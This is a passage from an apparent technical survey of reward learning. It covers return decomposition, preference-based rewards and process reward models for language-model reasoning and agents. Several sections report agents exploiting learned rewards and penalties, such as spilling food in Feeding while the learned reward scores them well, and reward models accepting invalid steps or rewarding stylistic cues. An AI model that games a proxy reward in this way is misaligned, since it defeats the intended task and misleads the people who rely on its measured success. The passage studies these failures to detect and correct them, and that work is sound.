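The largest effect came from hiding a cause. In a separate comparison on Feeding, the agent succeeded in 97.3% of episodes when the reward model could observe everything relevant. When it could not observe the food, the success rate fell to 4.0%. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded in 99.0% of episodes without observing the food, so the missing information was essential for learning the reward but not for doing the task. (The 97.3% is far above the 60.3% in the main experiment, so the set-ups evidently differed, and only the comparison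 between these figures is informative.)

EPIC also indicated a problem here before any agent had trained. On the training data, the learned reward's distance from the true reward was 0.684 with the food hidden and 0.165 with it visible. A missing cause may be easier to detect than a spurious correlation because it makes the model fit badly even on steps like those in the training data.

Refitting the reward model on the agent's own episodes did not solve the problem. In each of 50 rounds, Tien and colleagues collected ten episodes from the latest policy, added preferences for all the new pairs and continued training both the reward model and the agent. Test error was very low, but the agent still performed poorly. In the lamp example, a single episode of exploitation corrected a least-squares fit, but that fit used exact returns and only two features. A neural network with many inputs can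 fit a new episode in more ways that leave the underlying error in place.

In another experiment, they penalised the agent for straying from the kind of behaviour in the training data. They used a second network, which they did not update during training, to estimate how far the agent had strayed. The agent found ways to exploit this penalty as well, and performance got worse.

Preference learning failed in all three tasks, but Tien and colleagues say that they identified "a set of benchmarks that exhibit reward misidentification", so they chose the tasks because the problem occurs there. The experiments show that a model can pass a held-out test and still produce very bad behaviour, but not how often this happens.

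It is also unclear how many of the failures would have occurred if the rewards had been learned from returns instead of preferences. If few training episodes take the spoon past the patient's mouth, returns provide as little information about that region as preferences do, so the Feeding failure would probably still have occurred. The Reacher failure might not have, because the true reward there is a sum of penalties for distance and effort, and a wrong weight on joint speed would have produced errors in the predicted returns. With preferences, such an error is detectable only if it changes which of two episodes has the higher predicted return.

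### Planted cues in a grid world

Researchers who plant a spurious cue on purpose can at least count how many runs are misled by it. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* took this approach in six small grid-world tasks, again with preference labels. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. A successful agent stops at the goal, so still water predicts success, but the water also settles if the agent stops anywhere else. In the other three, the goal usually has a particular position or colour during training, and this pattern disappears in testing.

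The training episodes came from a nearly random, a half-trained and an expert version of the same agent. A similar mixture made skill a confounder in the lamp example. Episodes with low returns made up at most 10% of the data, to imitate real settings in which failures are expensive. That left few episodes in which the water was still but the agent had not reached the goal.

Each method was run five times per task, and results varied sharply between runs. On the simplest water task, the standard method averaged a return of 12.9 with a standard deviation of 8.2, because some runs learned the right goal and others learned to pursue the cue. When several explanations fit the data, chance factors such as the network's starting weights or the choice of comparisons can determine which one the model learns.

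In a larger experiment with 25 runs, the standard method failed in 6, or 24% (95% confidence interval about 9% to 45%). A run counted as a failure if the final policy's average return was 10 or less. The paper's method, IMPEC, selects comparisons expected to reduce the model's uncertainty the most, and sorts the episodes into a single ranking from which it derives further preferences. It failed in 2 of 25 runs, but the difference from the standard method could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

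The standard method improved with more data, but it still failed in some runs with six times as many comparisons as IMPEC. It needed ten times as many to produce results as consistent as IMPEC's.

The 24% figure applies to a task the researchers designed to be confusing. A low return is also imperfect evidence of confusion, because a run can fail for other reasons. Every method did badly on one of the six tasks, finding the right door, and the returns alone do not show whether the models followed the planted cue or learned nothing useful.

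### Rewards trained on returns

Experiments with returns look more favourable, but most of them used weaker tests. Gangwani and colleagues observed no unintended behaviour from uniform averaging. Besides the walking and running tasks, they tested it on a team of simulated rovers that had to meet at points of interest, and on a robot arm that had to insert a peg into a hole. On the peg task, the agent scored 160 with the computed rewards, 104 with the undivided final score and 90 with random actions.

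These scores rule out severe failures like those Tien and colleagues found in Reacher, but not moderate misplacement. An agent could waste much of its effort on spurious features and still beat one that had hardly improved on random actions. The researchers examined the rewards themselves only on the grid described earlier, where some were imprecise but did no harm. Ren and colleagues compared learned rewards with true ones and found a strong correlation, but in a task where nearly every step earns some reward.

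Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment*, chose tasks in which the important steps are rare and known. Their model predicts the reward at step t as

r_t ≈ g(s_t) · [c(s₀) + … + c(s_{t−1})] + b(s_t).

Here b is the part that the current state explains, c is the contribution of each earlier state, and g is a number between 0 and 1 that indicates whether earlier states matter at this point. When the agent enters a state s, it receives c(s) as an extra reward. If the environment gives reward only at the end, this is close to dividing the return among the states by least squares.

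In the simplest task, the agent moves left or right along a chain for ten steps and gets a point at the end only if it has visited a trigger state seven steps to the right of the start. The learned contribution was high at the trigger state and close to zero elsewhere. This task can reveal misplaced credit because the agent has to pass through the six states before the trigger, so visits to them also correlate with success. Those states probably received little credit because in many episodes the agent reached them and then turned back.

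The second task was a game of catching falling balls, with the number of catches revealed only after all 20 balls had fallen. The agent learned to catch all 20 within 60 million steps. Without the learned contributions, it caught an average of 13 after 200 million steps. In three example episodes from different stages of training, the learned contribution rose sharply at each catch and dipped at each miss.

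In the third task, the agent can pick up a key, then spends 60 steps collecting apples for immediate rewards, and then reaches a door that gives a reward only if the agent has the key. The contribution rose sharply at the key and stayed nearly flat while the agent collected apples. The apples add noise to the return but are unrelated to the key, so the task does not test whether the model can ignore a confounded feature.

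Raposo and colleagues also trained an agent on the Atari game Skiing, which penalises all missed gates at the end of the game. The agent received only the learned contributions as rewards and reached human-level scores in under 1.5 billion steps, compared with 43.5 billion for the best earlier agent. This shows that maximising the learned reward can produce good play, though the paper does not show which moments received credit. The published curve covers only the best four of 40 runs with varying settings. Some of the others did much worse, and misplaced credit is one of several possible reasons.

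The method has no safeguard against misplacing credit among features that always occur together. Raposo and colleagues acknowledge that when several states predict the same reward, the division of credit between them is "unconstrained". They also note that adding the extra rewards can result in the same reward being counted twice, although this caused no trouble in their experiments.

Selvakumar's watch-repair test of RUDDER, described earlier, compared the agent's decisions with known correct answers. On average, repairing a watch gains 3.5 points for two of the four brands and loses 1.5 for the other two. Random events during transport make the return vary by about 11 points, which is several times the average gain or loss from repairing.

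RUDDER learned to decide correctly in all 20 runs. The fastest took 1,603 episodes and another took 10,936. Training stopped as soon as 95% of recent decisions were correct, so the final accuracy shows only that each run reached that threshold. Selvakumar did not examine RUDDER's rewards for individual steps. The transport events are not spurious features, because they affect the return even though the agent cannot influence them. The experiment shows that RUDDER can cope with heavy noise, but it does not show how RUDDER would handle a misleading correlation.

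*SpikeCredit* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) includes more informative controls. Its policy is a spiking neural network, whose units exchange brief pulses, and a second model uses the policy's internal activity to divide the return among the steps. The paper compares this method with three alternatives on four simulated locomotion tasks, with five runs each: giving every step the same share, using only the average level of activity, and using the activity in shuffled order. The full method had the highest average return on all four tasks. Shuffling keeps the activity but breaks its link to particular steps, so the full method's advantage over the shuffled version suggests that it mattered which steps received the credit.

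On the four-legged Ant, the per-step rewards made by dividing up the return had a correlation of 0.63 with the true ones. This is clearly better than chance but leaves about 60% of the variation in the true rewards unexplained. The method also makes the rewards in each new episode add up to that episode's true return, so an agent cannot raise its total by repeatedly collecting a wrongly credited feature. Good scores from this method are therefore weak evidence about methods that use a fixed reward model without the true return.

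Yu and colleagues also examined which measurements the credit model relied on. On Ant, it relied mainly on forward speed, which the task rewards. On the one-legged hopper and the two-legged walker, it relied mainly on the speeds of the joints and feet, which accompany forward movement but which the task does not reward. The agents still performed nearly as well as agents that received the true reward at every step, perhaps because it is hard for these robots to move their legs productively without moving forward.

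Two of the tests gave conflicting results on Ant. In the attribution analysis, action energy, which reflects how forcefully the robot moves, contributed little. Yet removing it and retraining cut the average return from 1,670 to 846. The exact drop is uncertain because results varied widely between runs, but a small measured contribution is not a reliable sign that a feature is unimportant.

The closest thing to a failure with returns comes from Early and colleagues. In their version of Lunar Lander, the craft has to stay on the landing pad for 50 steps, then take off and hover. They trained agents on rewards from each of the three models with memory. All the agents learned to stay on the pad and earned the maximum of 49 points for it. Only those trained with the model that also had direct access to the current step reliably learned to hover, which was worth around 200 points. The others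 almost never earned anything for it.

The weaker models may not have assigned credit to hovering, or their rewards may have been too hard to learn from. Agents trained on the true reward also hovered less well than those trained on the best learned reward, so the task is difficult even when the credit is correct. In another task, the agent must charge up before entering the treasure zone. Early and colleagues plotted the best model's rewards for this task against the agent's position and charge. In the treasure zone, the reward correctly rose with the charge.

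Early and colleagues also tested wrong labels by swapping returns between episodes. With one exception, their best model's errors were as large as those of the memoryless model with correct labels only when at least 30% of the labels were swapped. In this experiment they measured prediction errors on test episodes, which may have missed damage to agents' behavior. Tien and colleagues measured what agents did and found that it got worse with 3% of labels wrong.

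### The tally across control tasks

The table brings together the tasks in which someone tested the credit or the behaviour it produced.

| Task | Feedback | Test applied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, Feeding, Itch Scratching (Tien and colleagues) | Preferences | Known reward, saliency, refitting without features, true score of the optimised policy | Failure in all three, which the researchers chose because they show it |
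| Lunar Lander (Tien and colleagues) | Preferences | True score and ranking of two agents | Failure at all three data sizes |
| Half-Cheetah (Tien and colleagues) | Preferences | True score and ranking of two agents | Clear failure only with the smallest data set |
| Six grid-world tasks with planted cues (*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*) | Preferences | True score | 6 of 25 runs failed in the largest experiment |
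| Locomotion, rovers, peg insertion (Gangwani and colleagues) | Returns | True score | No unintended behaviour seen |
| Simulated locomotion (Ren and colleagues) | Returns | Known reward | Strong correlation with forward movement |
| Chain, catching balls, key and door (Raposo and colleagues) | Delayed rewards | Credit at known events | Credit on the right events |
| Atari Skiing (Raposo and colleagues) | Returns | True score | Human level in the best 4 of 40 runs |
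| Watch repair (Selvakumar) | Returns | Known best decisions | 95% correct in all 20 runs |
| Four navigation tasks and Lunar Lander with hovering (Early and colleagues) | Returns | Known reward, true score | Best predictor of returns had poor step rewards on two tasks; two of three models failed to teach hovering |
| Ant, Hopper, Swimmer, Walker (Yu and colleagues) | Returns | Known reward on Ant, true score with controls on all four | Correlation of 0.63 on Ant; better than all controls |

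The only usable failure rate is the 24% from the grid world, which was measured with preference labels on a deliberately misleading task. The table can't be used to estimate a rate for return decomposition in ordinary tasks. None of its return-trained studies included a planted feature that correlates with the return without affecting it, and researchers who develop a method have reason to pick tasks on which it works. The sample is also too small, since even if ten randomly chosen tasks showed no failure, the true rate could be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level.

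## Language models: step rewards learned from final answers

A language model that solves a mathematics problem writes a chain of steps and then an answer. A *process reward model* scores each step. Developers use the scores to pick the best of several solutions, to decide which partial solutions to continue, or as per-step rewards in training. They can train a process reward model on human marks for each step, as in PRM800K, a data set of roughly 40,000 solutions in which annotators marked the first error. Human marks are expensive, but a program can check a final answer at almost no cost. Many process reward models therefore learn from outcome labels, which mark only the final answer, and their developers have to divide that one mark among many steps.

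### Wrong steps and unhelpful steps

A step is valid if it follows from what came before. Valid steps often raise the chance of a correct final answer and invalid steps often lower it, but there are exceptions. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving a problem after two steps, and consider four possible third steps.

| Third step | Valid? | Chance of a correct answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|
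| A useful substitution | Yes | 80% |
| A correct but awkward expansion | Yes | 20% |
| "7 × 8 = 54", which the model usually notices later | No | 55% |
| "7 × 8 = 54", which the model rarely notices | No | 5% |

A reward model that measures the chance of success ranks the third row above the second, and one that measures validity does the reverse. Both can be accurate. Under the intervention test, the slip in the third row deserves little blame because the model usually repairs it, which is useful to know when training the same model further. Finding errors, or checking whether the reasoning supports the answer, requires a measure of validity instead. Several of the failures below occur because developers train a reward model on one property and use it to judge the other.

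### Implicit rewards

One method gets step rewards from a language model's own probabilities. Developers take two copies of the model, keep one fixed as the reference π_ref, and train the other, π_φ, on marked solutions. The reward for the token yₜ is

rₜ = β · log [π_φ(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / π_ref(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁)],

where β sets the scale. The reward is positive if the trained copy finds the token more likely than the reference does. With β = 0.05, a token whose probability rises from 0.3 to 0.6 earns about 0.035. The reward for a step is the sum over its tokens. Because the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, the rewards for a whole solution y add up to

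S = β · log [π_φ(y) / π_ref(y)].

During training, the sum of the step rewards goes into the logistic formula for outcome labels, so the method is return decomposition with a language model as the reward network.

Credit can be misplaced because the loss depends only on S, the sum of the token rewards. If z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the derivative of the loss with respect to each token's reward is σ(S) − z, where σ is the logistic function, so it is the same for every token. If the model gives a failed solution a 70% chance of being correct, training pushes down every token's reward equally, including the rewards of tokens in valid steps before the error. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, call this uniform credit and reject it because it treats the faulty step and the valid steps before it alike.

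After training, the rewards differ between steps, because training raises the reward of a step that also appears in successful solutions. But these differences come from associations between wording and outcomes across many solutions, and the same kind of association gave the lamp its credit.

### Labels from repeated completions

Another method has a language model finish the solution K times from each step. Let Aₖ be 1 if completion k reaches the correct answer and 0 otherwise. Developers use two kinds of label for the step:

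soft label = (A₁ + … + A_K) / K

hard label = max(A₁, …, A_K).

The soft label estimates the chance of success from that point on. The hard label is 1 if at least one completion succeeds. The reward model learns to predict the label from the problem and the steps so far.

A soft label is an estimated Q-value, and using Q-values directly as rewards can produce suboptimal policies. A developer training a policy on soft labels should therefore use the change in the label from one step to the next as the reward, rather than the label itself.

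Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, object that the validity of a step should not depend on which model finishes the solution. With the hard labels and K = 8 that they use, the label depends strongly on that model. If the model recovers from a wrong step 10% of the time, the step has a 57% chance of being labelled correct. If it recovers 25% of the time, the chance is 90%. A valid step in a problem so hard that only 5% of completions succeed has a 66% chance of being labelled wrong. Raising K to 64 would reduce that chance to 4%, but it would also raise the 57% chance of labelling a wrong step correct to 99.9%.

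Self-correction makes a wrong step look good. Suppose step 3 claims that 481 is prime, and the model corrects this later in the completion by factoring 481 as 13 × 37. The final answer is correct, so the completion counts in favour of step 3. A model that is better at correcting its own mistakes can therefore produce less accurate labels of whether each step is valid.

Xie and colleagues compared hard labels from seven completing models with human marks on PRM800K. The labels agreed with the marks for only 61% to 67% of steps. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.70 for a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters and 0.55 for a general model with 32 billion. This fits the self-correction explanation, but the two models also differ in their training.

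To repair the labels, the researchers had another language model read each successful completion and report whether a later step revises or contradicts step t. If it does, the completion counts as a failure for that step:

A′ₖ = Aₖ · (1 − Fₖ), where Fₖ = 1 if completion k later corrects step t.

With a 7-billion-parameter judge, F1 rose by 3.3 to 16.4 points for all seven completing models. Agreement with the human marks was still below 70%.

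A second stage deals with the remaining errors. After training the reward model, the researchers replaced labels with the model's predictions wherever the two differed by more than a threshold, then trained again. They did this three times, with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The procedure suits scattered errors, because a model trained on mostly correct labels will tend to make predictions that differ from the isolated wrong ones. It probably would not remove a systematic error. If the labels are consistently too high for steps that contain a certain phrase, the model's predictions will be too high as well, and the difference will be too small to trigger a correction.

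The resulting reward models were tested on ProcessBench, about 3,400 solutions in which people marked the first wrong step, if there was one. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of how often a reward model finds the exact first error in a flawed solution and how often it finds no error in a flawless one. The average F1 over four groups of problems was 30.4 with raw completion labels, 44.3 after the judge corrected them, and 57.4 after the repeated retraining.

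In one of the paper's examples, the model trained on raw labels gave the false claim that 481 is prime a score of 88.9 out of 100, and the final model gave it 35.8. In another, the model trained on raw labels gave a correct conversion between number bases a score of 40.3, and the final model gave it 89.1.

### The weakest link

Jia and colleagues reject completion labels as well as uniform credit, because a completion label depends on what comes after the step. They start instead from the principle that a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link. Let yₜ be 1 if the first t steps contain an error and 0 if they do not. The label for the whole solution is then

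y = max(y₁, …, y_T).

This is a problem in *multiple-instance learning*, where the training data has labels only for groups of items, but the model has to classify each item. Early and colleagues applied the same framework to returns in navigation tasks. For language models, the group is a solution and each item is a *prefix*, the solution up to some step. The reward model estimates the probability pₜ that each prefix contains an error. A *pooling* formula combines these probabilities into one prediction for the solution, which is compared with the outcome label during training.

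Taking the maximum of the probabilities failed. The trained model gave near-zero error probabilities to all the early prefixes of flawed solutions and a high one only at the end. Its F1 on the mathematics problems in ProcessBench first rose and then collapsed. The last prefix contains the entire solution, so the model can predict the outcome from that prefix alone. A Transformer trained by least squares can likewise put the whole return on the last step.

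The paper's remedy is a weighted average in which prefixes with higher error probabilities get more weight:

p̂ = w₁p₁ + … + w_T p_T, with wₜ = exp(pₜ/α) / [exp(p₁/α) + … + exp(p_T/α)].

The temperature α controls how even the weights are. The pooled prediction approaches the maximum when α is very small and the plain average when α is very large. The following table shows the pooled prediction for a failed four-step solution whose first error is in the third step. Training pushes this prediction towards 1.

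| Error probabilities for the four prefixes | Maximum | α = 0.2 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1 (only the end) | 1 | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 (the truth) | 1 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 (everything) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The maximum does not distinguish the three rows. With α = 1, the loss is high if the model flags an error only at the end, but on this solution it is lowest when the model flags every prefix, including the two valid ones. Successful solutions counteract this, because flagging similar valid prefixes there increases the loss. A valid opening can still be flagged if it occurs mostly in failed solutions, perhaps because it belongs to a hard type of problem. A small α protects valid openings better but does little to train the model to locate the first error.

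Jia and colleagues prove that for a small enough α, the true prefix labels are the only minimum of the expected loss. The proof assumes a limit on how much more often valid prefixes appear in failed solutions than in successful ones, and it concerns the ideal minimum, which actual training may not reach. Their main experiments used α = 1, chosen because it gave the best F1 on one of the four ProcessBench groups. The method therefore used some human step marks to set α, but none to train the reward model.

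Several reward models were trained from the same 7-billion-parameter language model. The last two columns show the results for Omni-MATH, one of the harder problem sets.

| Training method | Average F1 | First errors located (Omni-MATH) | Flawless solutions recognised (Omni-MATH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion labels (MathShepherd) | 27.8 | 4.2% | 91.3% |
| Implicit rewards (ImplicitPRM) | 32.5 | 24.1% | 26.1% |
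| Ranking based on completion labels (PQM) | 38.1 | 14.8% | 71.4% |
| Weakest link | 40.2 | 11.3% | 84.6% |

The weakest-link method had the best average but still missed nearly nine in ten first errors on Omni-MATH. Implicit rewards located more of them but also wrongly reported errors in three quarters of the flawless solutions. With a smaller base model, the weakest-link method's lead was larger, at 37.6 against 30.9 for the next best method. Its lead almost disappeared when the reward models were used to choose the best of 8, 32 or 64 solutions. On average, the answer it chose was correct in 55.2% of cases, compared with 54.2% for the next best method and 50.2% for a simple majority vote.

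The researchers compared the weakest-link method with a model trained on every step label, using reasoning in 14 subjects, including law and physics. The weakest-link method reached an F1 of 46.0, and the model trained on step labels reached 49.5. However, the researchers derived the solution labels for this test from the step labels, marking a solution wrong if any of its steps was wrong. The method's training data therefore included no flawed solutions marked correct just because their final answers were right.

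In a similar test with human marks from PRM800K, the method scored 64.3 on ProcessBench, close to the model trained on all step labels. These small gaps show that pooling can recover most of the information about steps from clean labels for whole solutions, but not that final answers are nearly as good as step labels. According to the paper, the method still lags behind reward models trained on human step labels.

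Flawed solutions with correct answers do not seem to be the main reason for the lower scores with final answers. When the researchers replaced 20% of the flawless solutions in the PRM800K experiment with flawed ones and kept the label "correct", F1 fell only from 64.3 to 62.0. The two experiments also used different base models and training solutions, and either could explain much of the gap between 64.3 and 40.2.

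### When the label follows the style

A reward model can also learn to recognise how a step is written. Song, Song and colleagues (2025) derive the conditions for this in *Causal Reward Adjustment*. Let X be the reasoning, Y its label (1 for correct), and Z a variable that is 1 if the reasoning contains a stylistic pattern unrelated to validity, such as a stock phrase. The pattern affects the wording of the reasoning and, if annotators like it, the label, so it is a confounder.

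A reward model that predicts labels well approximates the average label for each piece of reasoning x. We can split this average according to whether the pattern is present:

E[Y | X = x] = E[Y | X = x, Z = 1] · P(Z = 1 | X = x) + E[Y | X = x, Z = 0] · P(Z = 0 | X = x).

Suppose that annotators nearly always approve of reasoning with the pattern and nearly always reject reasoning without it. The first expectation is then close to 1 and the second close to 0, which leaves

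E[Y | X = x] ≈ P(Z = 1 | X = x).

The best predictor of the labels is now a detector for the pattern, and validity has dropped out of the formula.

Real labels are unlikely to be this bad, but a milder bias can also reverse a ranking. Suppose the average labels are as follows.

| | Pattern present | Pattern absent |
|---|---|---|
| Valid step | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Invalid step | 0.6 | 0.1 |

An accurate predictor gives an invalid step with the pattern 0.6 and a valid step without it 0.5. *Backdoor adjustment*, a standard correction for confounding, instead averages over the pattern in the same proportions for every step:

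E[Y | do(X = x)] = E[Y | X = x, Z = 1] · P(Z = 1) + E[Y | X = x, Z = 0] · P(Z = 0).

If half of all steps have the pattern, every valid step now scores 0.7 and every invalid one 0.35. But the adjustment fails in the derivation's extreme case, where the labels depend only on the pattern. Such labels contain no information about validity, so every step gets the same score, P(Z = 1).

Such a bias can also arise with completion labels, which don't depend on annotators' taste in style. A stronger model may write in a recognisable style and also solve more problems, in which case skill is the common cause of both, as in the lamp example.

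Song and colleagues apply the adjustment by changing the pattern inside the reward model. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the reward model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They then select the features whose activity differs most between wrong steps with high scores and all other steps. For each new step, they set those features to a range of typical values and average the resulting scores, weighting each score by how common its value is.

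In the experiments, wrong steps with high scores appeared in 49.5% of the cases with a wrong final answer. One such step required x to be both at least 5 and at most −5, and the reward model gave it 0.973 out of 1. The researchers tested the adjustment with two reward models and three solvers, using the scores to choose which partial solutions to continue. The adjustment raised average accuracy from 57.3% to 60.2% on the MATH benchmark and from 77.9% to 79.5% on the easier GSM8K.

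The adjustment lowered the scores of highly rated wrong steps by about 0.04 on average, while changing randomly chosen features had almost no effect. The selected features therefore seem to contribute to these mistakenly high scores. They are not necessarily stylistic, since the same selection would also pick out a topic or a type of calculation on which the reward model often errs. A drop of 0.04 is also small for steps that score above 0.8 or 0.9, so most of their high score probably has other causes.

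### How often wrong steps pass

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) measures how often reward models accept wrong steps (false positives). The test set, PRMBench, includes redundant and unsound steps as well as plain errors.

| Reward model | Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 78.8% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 69.3% | 4.6% |
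| ThinkPRM-7B | 49.1% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4o | 41.8% | 17.1% |
| GenPRM-7B | 26.1% | 47.8% |

Part of the cause is an imbalance in the training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the solutions are, because one error makes a solution incorrect even if it has many good steps. A model that accepts every step is therefore right about 73.1% of them. This bias toward accepting steps can arise without any spurious feature, even when every label is accurate.

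The paper's remedy, PRISM, trains on pairs of steps that continue the same partial solution, one correct and one wrong, and minimises

−log σ(r̂(correct step) − r̂(wrong step)).

Both steps in a pair follow the same problem and the same earlier steps, so the model cannot tell them apart by topic or by the quality of what came before. The researchers created further pairs in which the wrong continuation is a later step from the same solution, so it may be true but comes too early.

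Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, PRISM cut the share of wrong steps accepted from 69.3% to 47.1%, but the share of correct steps rejected rose to 12.7%. On ProcessBench, F1 scores hardly changed on GSM8K (81.8 to 82.4) and MATH (77.2 to 77.0), and fell by one or two points on the two harder groups.

Agrawal and colleagues argue that the exchange is worthwhile because false positives do more harm when a reward model selects solutions. Suppose a share p of a solver's answers is correct, and the reward model accepts all of these and a share f of the wrong ones. If the system picks at random among the accepted answers, then with many samples the chance of a correct pick approaches

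p / (p + (1 − p)·f).

For p = 0.3, this limit is 38% when f is 0.693 and 48% when f is 0.471. Drawing more samples does not raise it. If the reward model instead rejects some correct answers but accepts no wrong ones, drawing more samples eventually solves the problem. The two percentages are only illustrations, because PRISM's rates are for steps rather than whole solutions and real reward models give graded scores.

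A small language model trained on the step rewards reached 42.5% accuracy on GSM8K with PRISM, compared with 31.2% with the original reward model. With PRISM, its accuracy was also higher on two other benchmarks, stayed at zero on one and was slightly lower on two.

### Implicit rewards for agents

For a language model that acts as an agent, a step is an action such as a search or a click, together with the reasoning that precedes it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, give each action aₜ the reward

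rₜ = β · log [π_φ(aₜ | history) / π_old(aₜ | history)],

where π_old is the agent's policy before the current update. They train π_φ on pairs of episodes, a better one τ⁺ and a worse one τ⁻, by minimising

−log σ(S(τ⁺) − S(τ⁻)),

where S again adds up the step rewards. This is the Bradley-Terry formula for preferences. Every action in the better episode gets the same upward push, so an idle click that is more common in successful episodes can earn a positive reward.

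Their method, iStar, has two safeguards. It refits the reward model on the agent's latest episodes throughout training, and it keeps the outcome as a separate part of the learning signal. The update for an action uses

A(aₜ) = A_episode + α · A_step,

where the first term compares the episode's outcome with those of other attempts at the same task, the second compares the action's reward with the rewards of all actions in those attempts, and α is a weight.

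The researchers tested variants of the method on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and on VisualSokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets. Each success rate in the table comes from a single run.

| Learning signal | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 76.6% | 85.9% |
| Outcome and the simulator's own step rewards | – | 87.5% |
| Step rewards added to the outcome before the comparison | 81.3% | 88.3% |
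| A separate reward for each token | 82.0% | 89.1% |
| Full method | 89.1% | 93.0% |

The evidence for an overall benefit is stronger than the evidence for how the variants rank. Over three runs, the average success rate rose from 77.4% to 86.5% in WebShop and from 86.3% to 91.7% in VisualSokoban. On a third benchmark, which scores social conversations from 0 to 10, the best model gained 0.14 points in one setting and 0.48 in another. The paper reports these gains as 14% and 48%, but they are about 2% and 7% of the earlier scores.

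Liu and colleagues did not check which actions received credit. In VisualSokoban, agents trained on their learned rewards did better than agents trained on the simulator's own step rewards, so an agent's success rate is a poor guide to whether a reward model has identified the right steps. Assigning rewards to individual tokens worked less well than assigning them to whole actions, perhaps because it makes the learning signal noisier.

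### Successful episodes with harmful steps

A successful episode can include steps that did nothing for the outcome or made it less likely. *TRIAGE* (2026) reports an audit of 18 episodes from a household simulation, a question-answering task with web search, and WebShop. Two annotators labelled 135 actions and agreed on 88.1% of them, and a third person settled the rest. The label *regression* covered actions that damaged the state of the task, such as a wrong purchase, and repeated actions that revealed nothing new.

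Of the roughly 90 labelled actions in successful episodes, 35 were regressions. These deserved no credit, but a method that rewards every action in a successful episode would have reinforced them all. The same method would have discouraged 21 useful exploratory actions in the failed episodes. The sample is small, and the 35 regressions include both real damage and harmless repetition. Confirming that a particular action made no difference would require replaying the episode without it.

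*TRIAGE* also tests a model that learns from outcomes to predict success at each step. With its predictions as a baseline for credit, the success rate rose from 79.6% to 85.2% in the household tasks, but only from 70.1% to 70.8% in WebShop. Many regressions in WebShop are clicks on an option the agent has already selected. These clicks barely change how the page looks, so the predicted chance of success stays nearly the same.

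In the paper's own method, a language model assigns each action a role without access to the final outcome. Decisive progress scores 1, useful exploration 0.5, harmless idling −0.1 and regression −0.5. The method adds a fraction of this score to the credit from the outcome. Success on WebShop was 77.2%, compared with 73.1% without the penalty for regression.

The method depends on an accurate judging model. The model's F1 for identifying regressions in successful episodes was 86.1 when it could reason before answering and 29.2 when it could not. Agents trained with the labels made without reasoning did worse than agents trained on outcomes alone in WebShop (65.4% against 70.1%) and in the household tasks, but slightly better in question answering.

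### How far the rates can be compared

The rates in this section come from different tests, and how reliable a model appears depends heavily on which errors the test contains. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepts 69.3% of the wrong steps in PRMBench, but on the MATH problems in ProcessBench it finds the exact first error in 68.0% of flawed solutions.

The results also differ in what the reward models learned from.

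| Result | What the reward model learned from |
|---|---|
| ProcessBench F1 of 32.5 for implicit rewards and 40.2 for the weakest link (Jia and colleagues) | Final answers |
| ProcessBench F1 of 30.4 (Xie and colleagues) | Completion labels, which come from final answers |
| ProcessBench F1 of 57.4 (Xie and colleagues) | Completion labels corrected by a language model |
| F1 of 46.0, against 49.5 with step labels (Jia and colleagues) | Solution labels derived from step labels |
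| 69.3% of wrong steps accepted (Agrawal and colleagues) | Completion labels that the developers filtered |
| 47.1% of wrong steps accepted (Agrawal and colleagues) | The same, followed by human step labels |
| Highly rated wrong steps in 49.5% of failures (Song and colleagues) | Completion labels, filtered for one of the two reward models |
| 35 regressions among roughly 90 actions in successes (*TRIAGE*) | No reward model; people labelled the actions |

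Only the ProcessBench scores from final answers and from completion labels can be compared fairly directly, because they come from the same test and from reward models of the same size, although the training solutions differed. The gain from 30.4 to 57.4 also depended on a language model that judged the completions, so it did not come from final answers alone.

These figures don't measure how often spurious features cause misplaced credit. A reward model may accept a wrong step because of the step's style, because most of the steps it was trained on were correct, because the completing model could repair the error, or because the mathematics is too hard for it. Apart from GPT-4o, the reward models in these tests had at most about 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may miss fewer errors.

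## Keeping irrelevant features out of the learned reward

When the returns are consistent with more than one division of credit, choosing between them requires other information. Some methods restrict which features the reward model can use, so that a feature such as the lamp cannot receive credit even if it predicts the return well. Others change or delete an action and check whether the outcome changes. Restricting the features requires knowing which ones matter, while changing or deleting actions usually requires rerunning parts of an episode.

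### Masks on the reward model's inputs

In the Reacher task, Tien and colleagues greatly improved the agent by removing eight irrelevant inputs by hand. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Reward Redistribution in Reinforcement Learning*, try to learn which inputs to remove. Their method, Generative Return Decomposition (GRD), multiplies each input by 0 or 1 before it reaches the reward network g:

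r̂(s, a) = g(m_s ⊙ s, m_a ⊙ a).

The masks m_s and m_a contain a 0 or 1 for each number in the state and action, and ⊙ multiplies each number by its mask value. An input with a mask value of 0 cannot affect the reward. Other masks show which parts of the state and action influence each part of the next state.

GRD learns a probability P for each of these links and samples the masks from the probabilities during training. When it computes rewards for the agent, it keeps the links that are more likely than not. Training minimises the sum of three terms:

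1. the squared gap between the return and the sum of the learned rewards, as in least squares
2. the error in predicting the next state, which trains the masks between one state and the next
3. a sparsity penalty, which is a weighted sum of log P over all the links.

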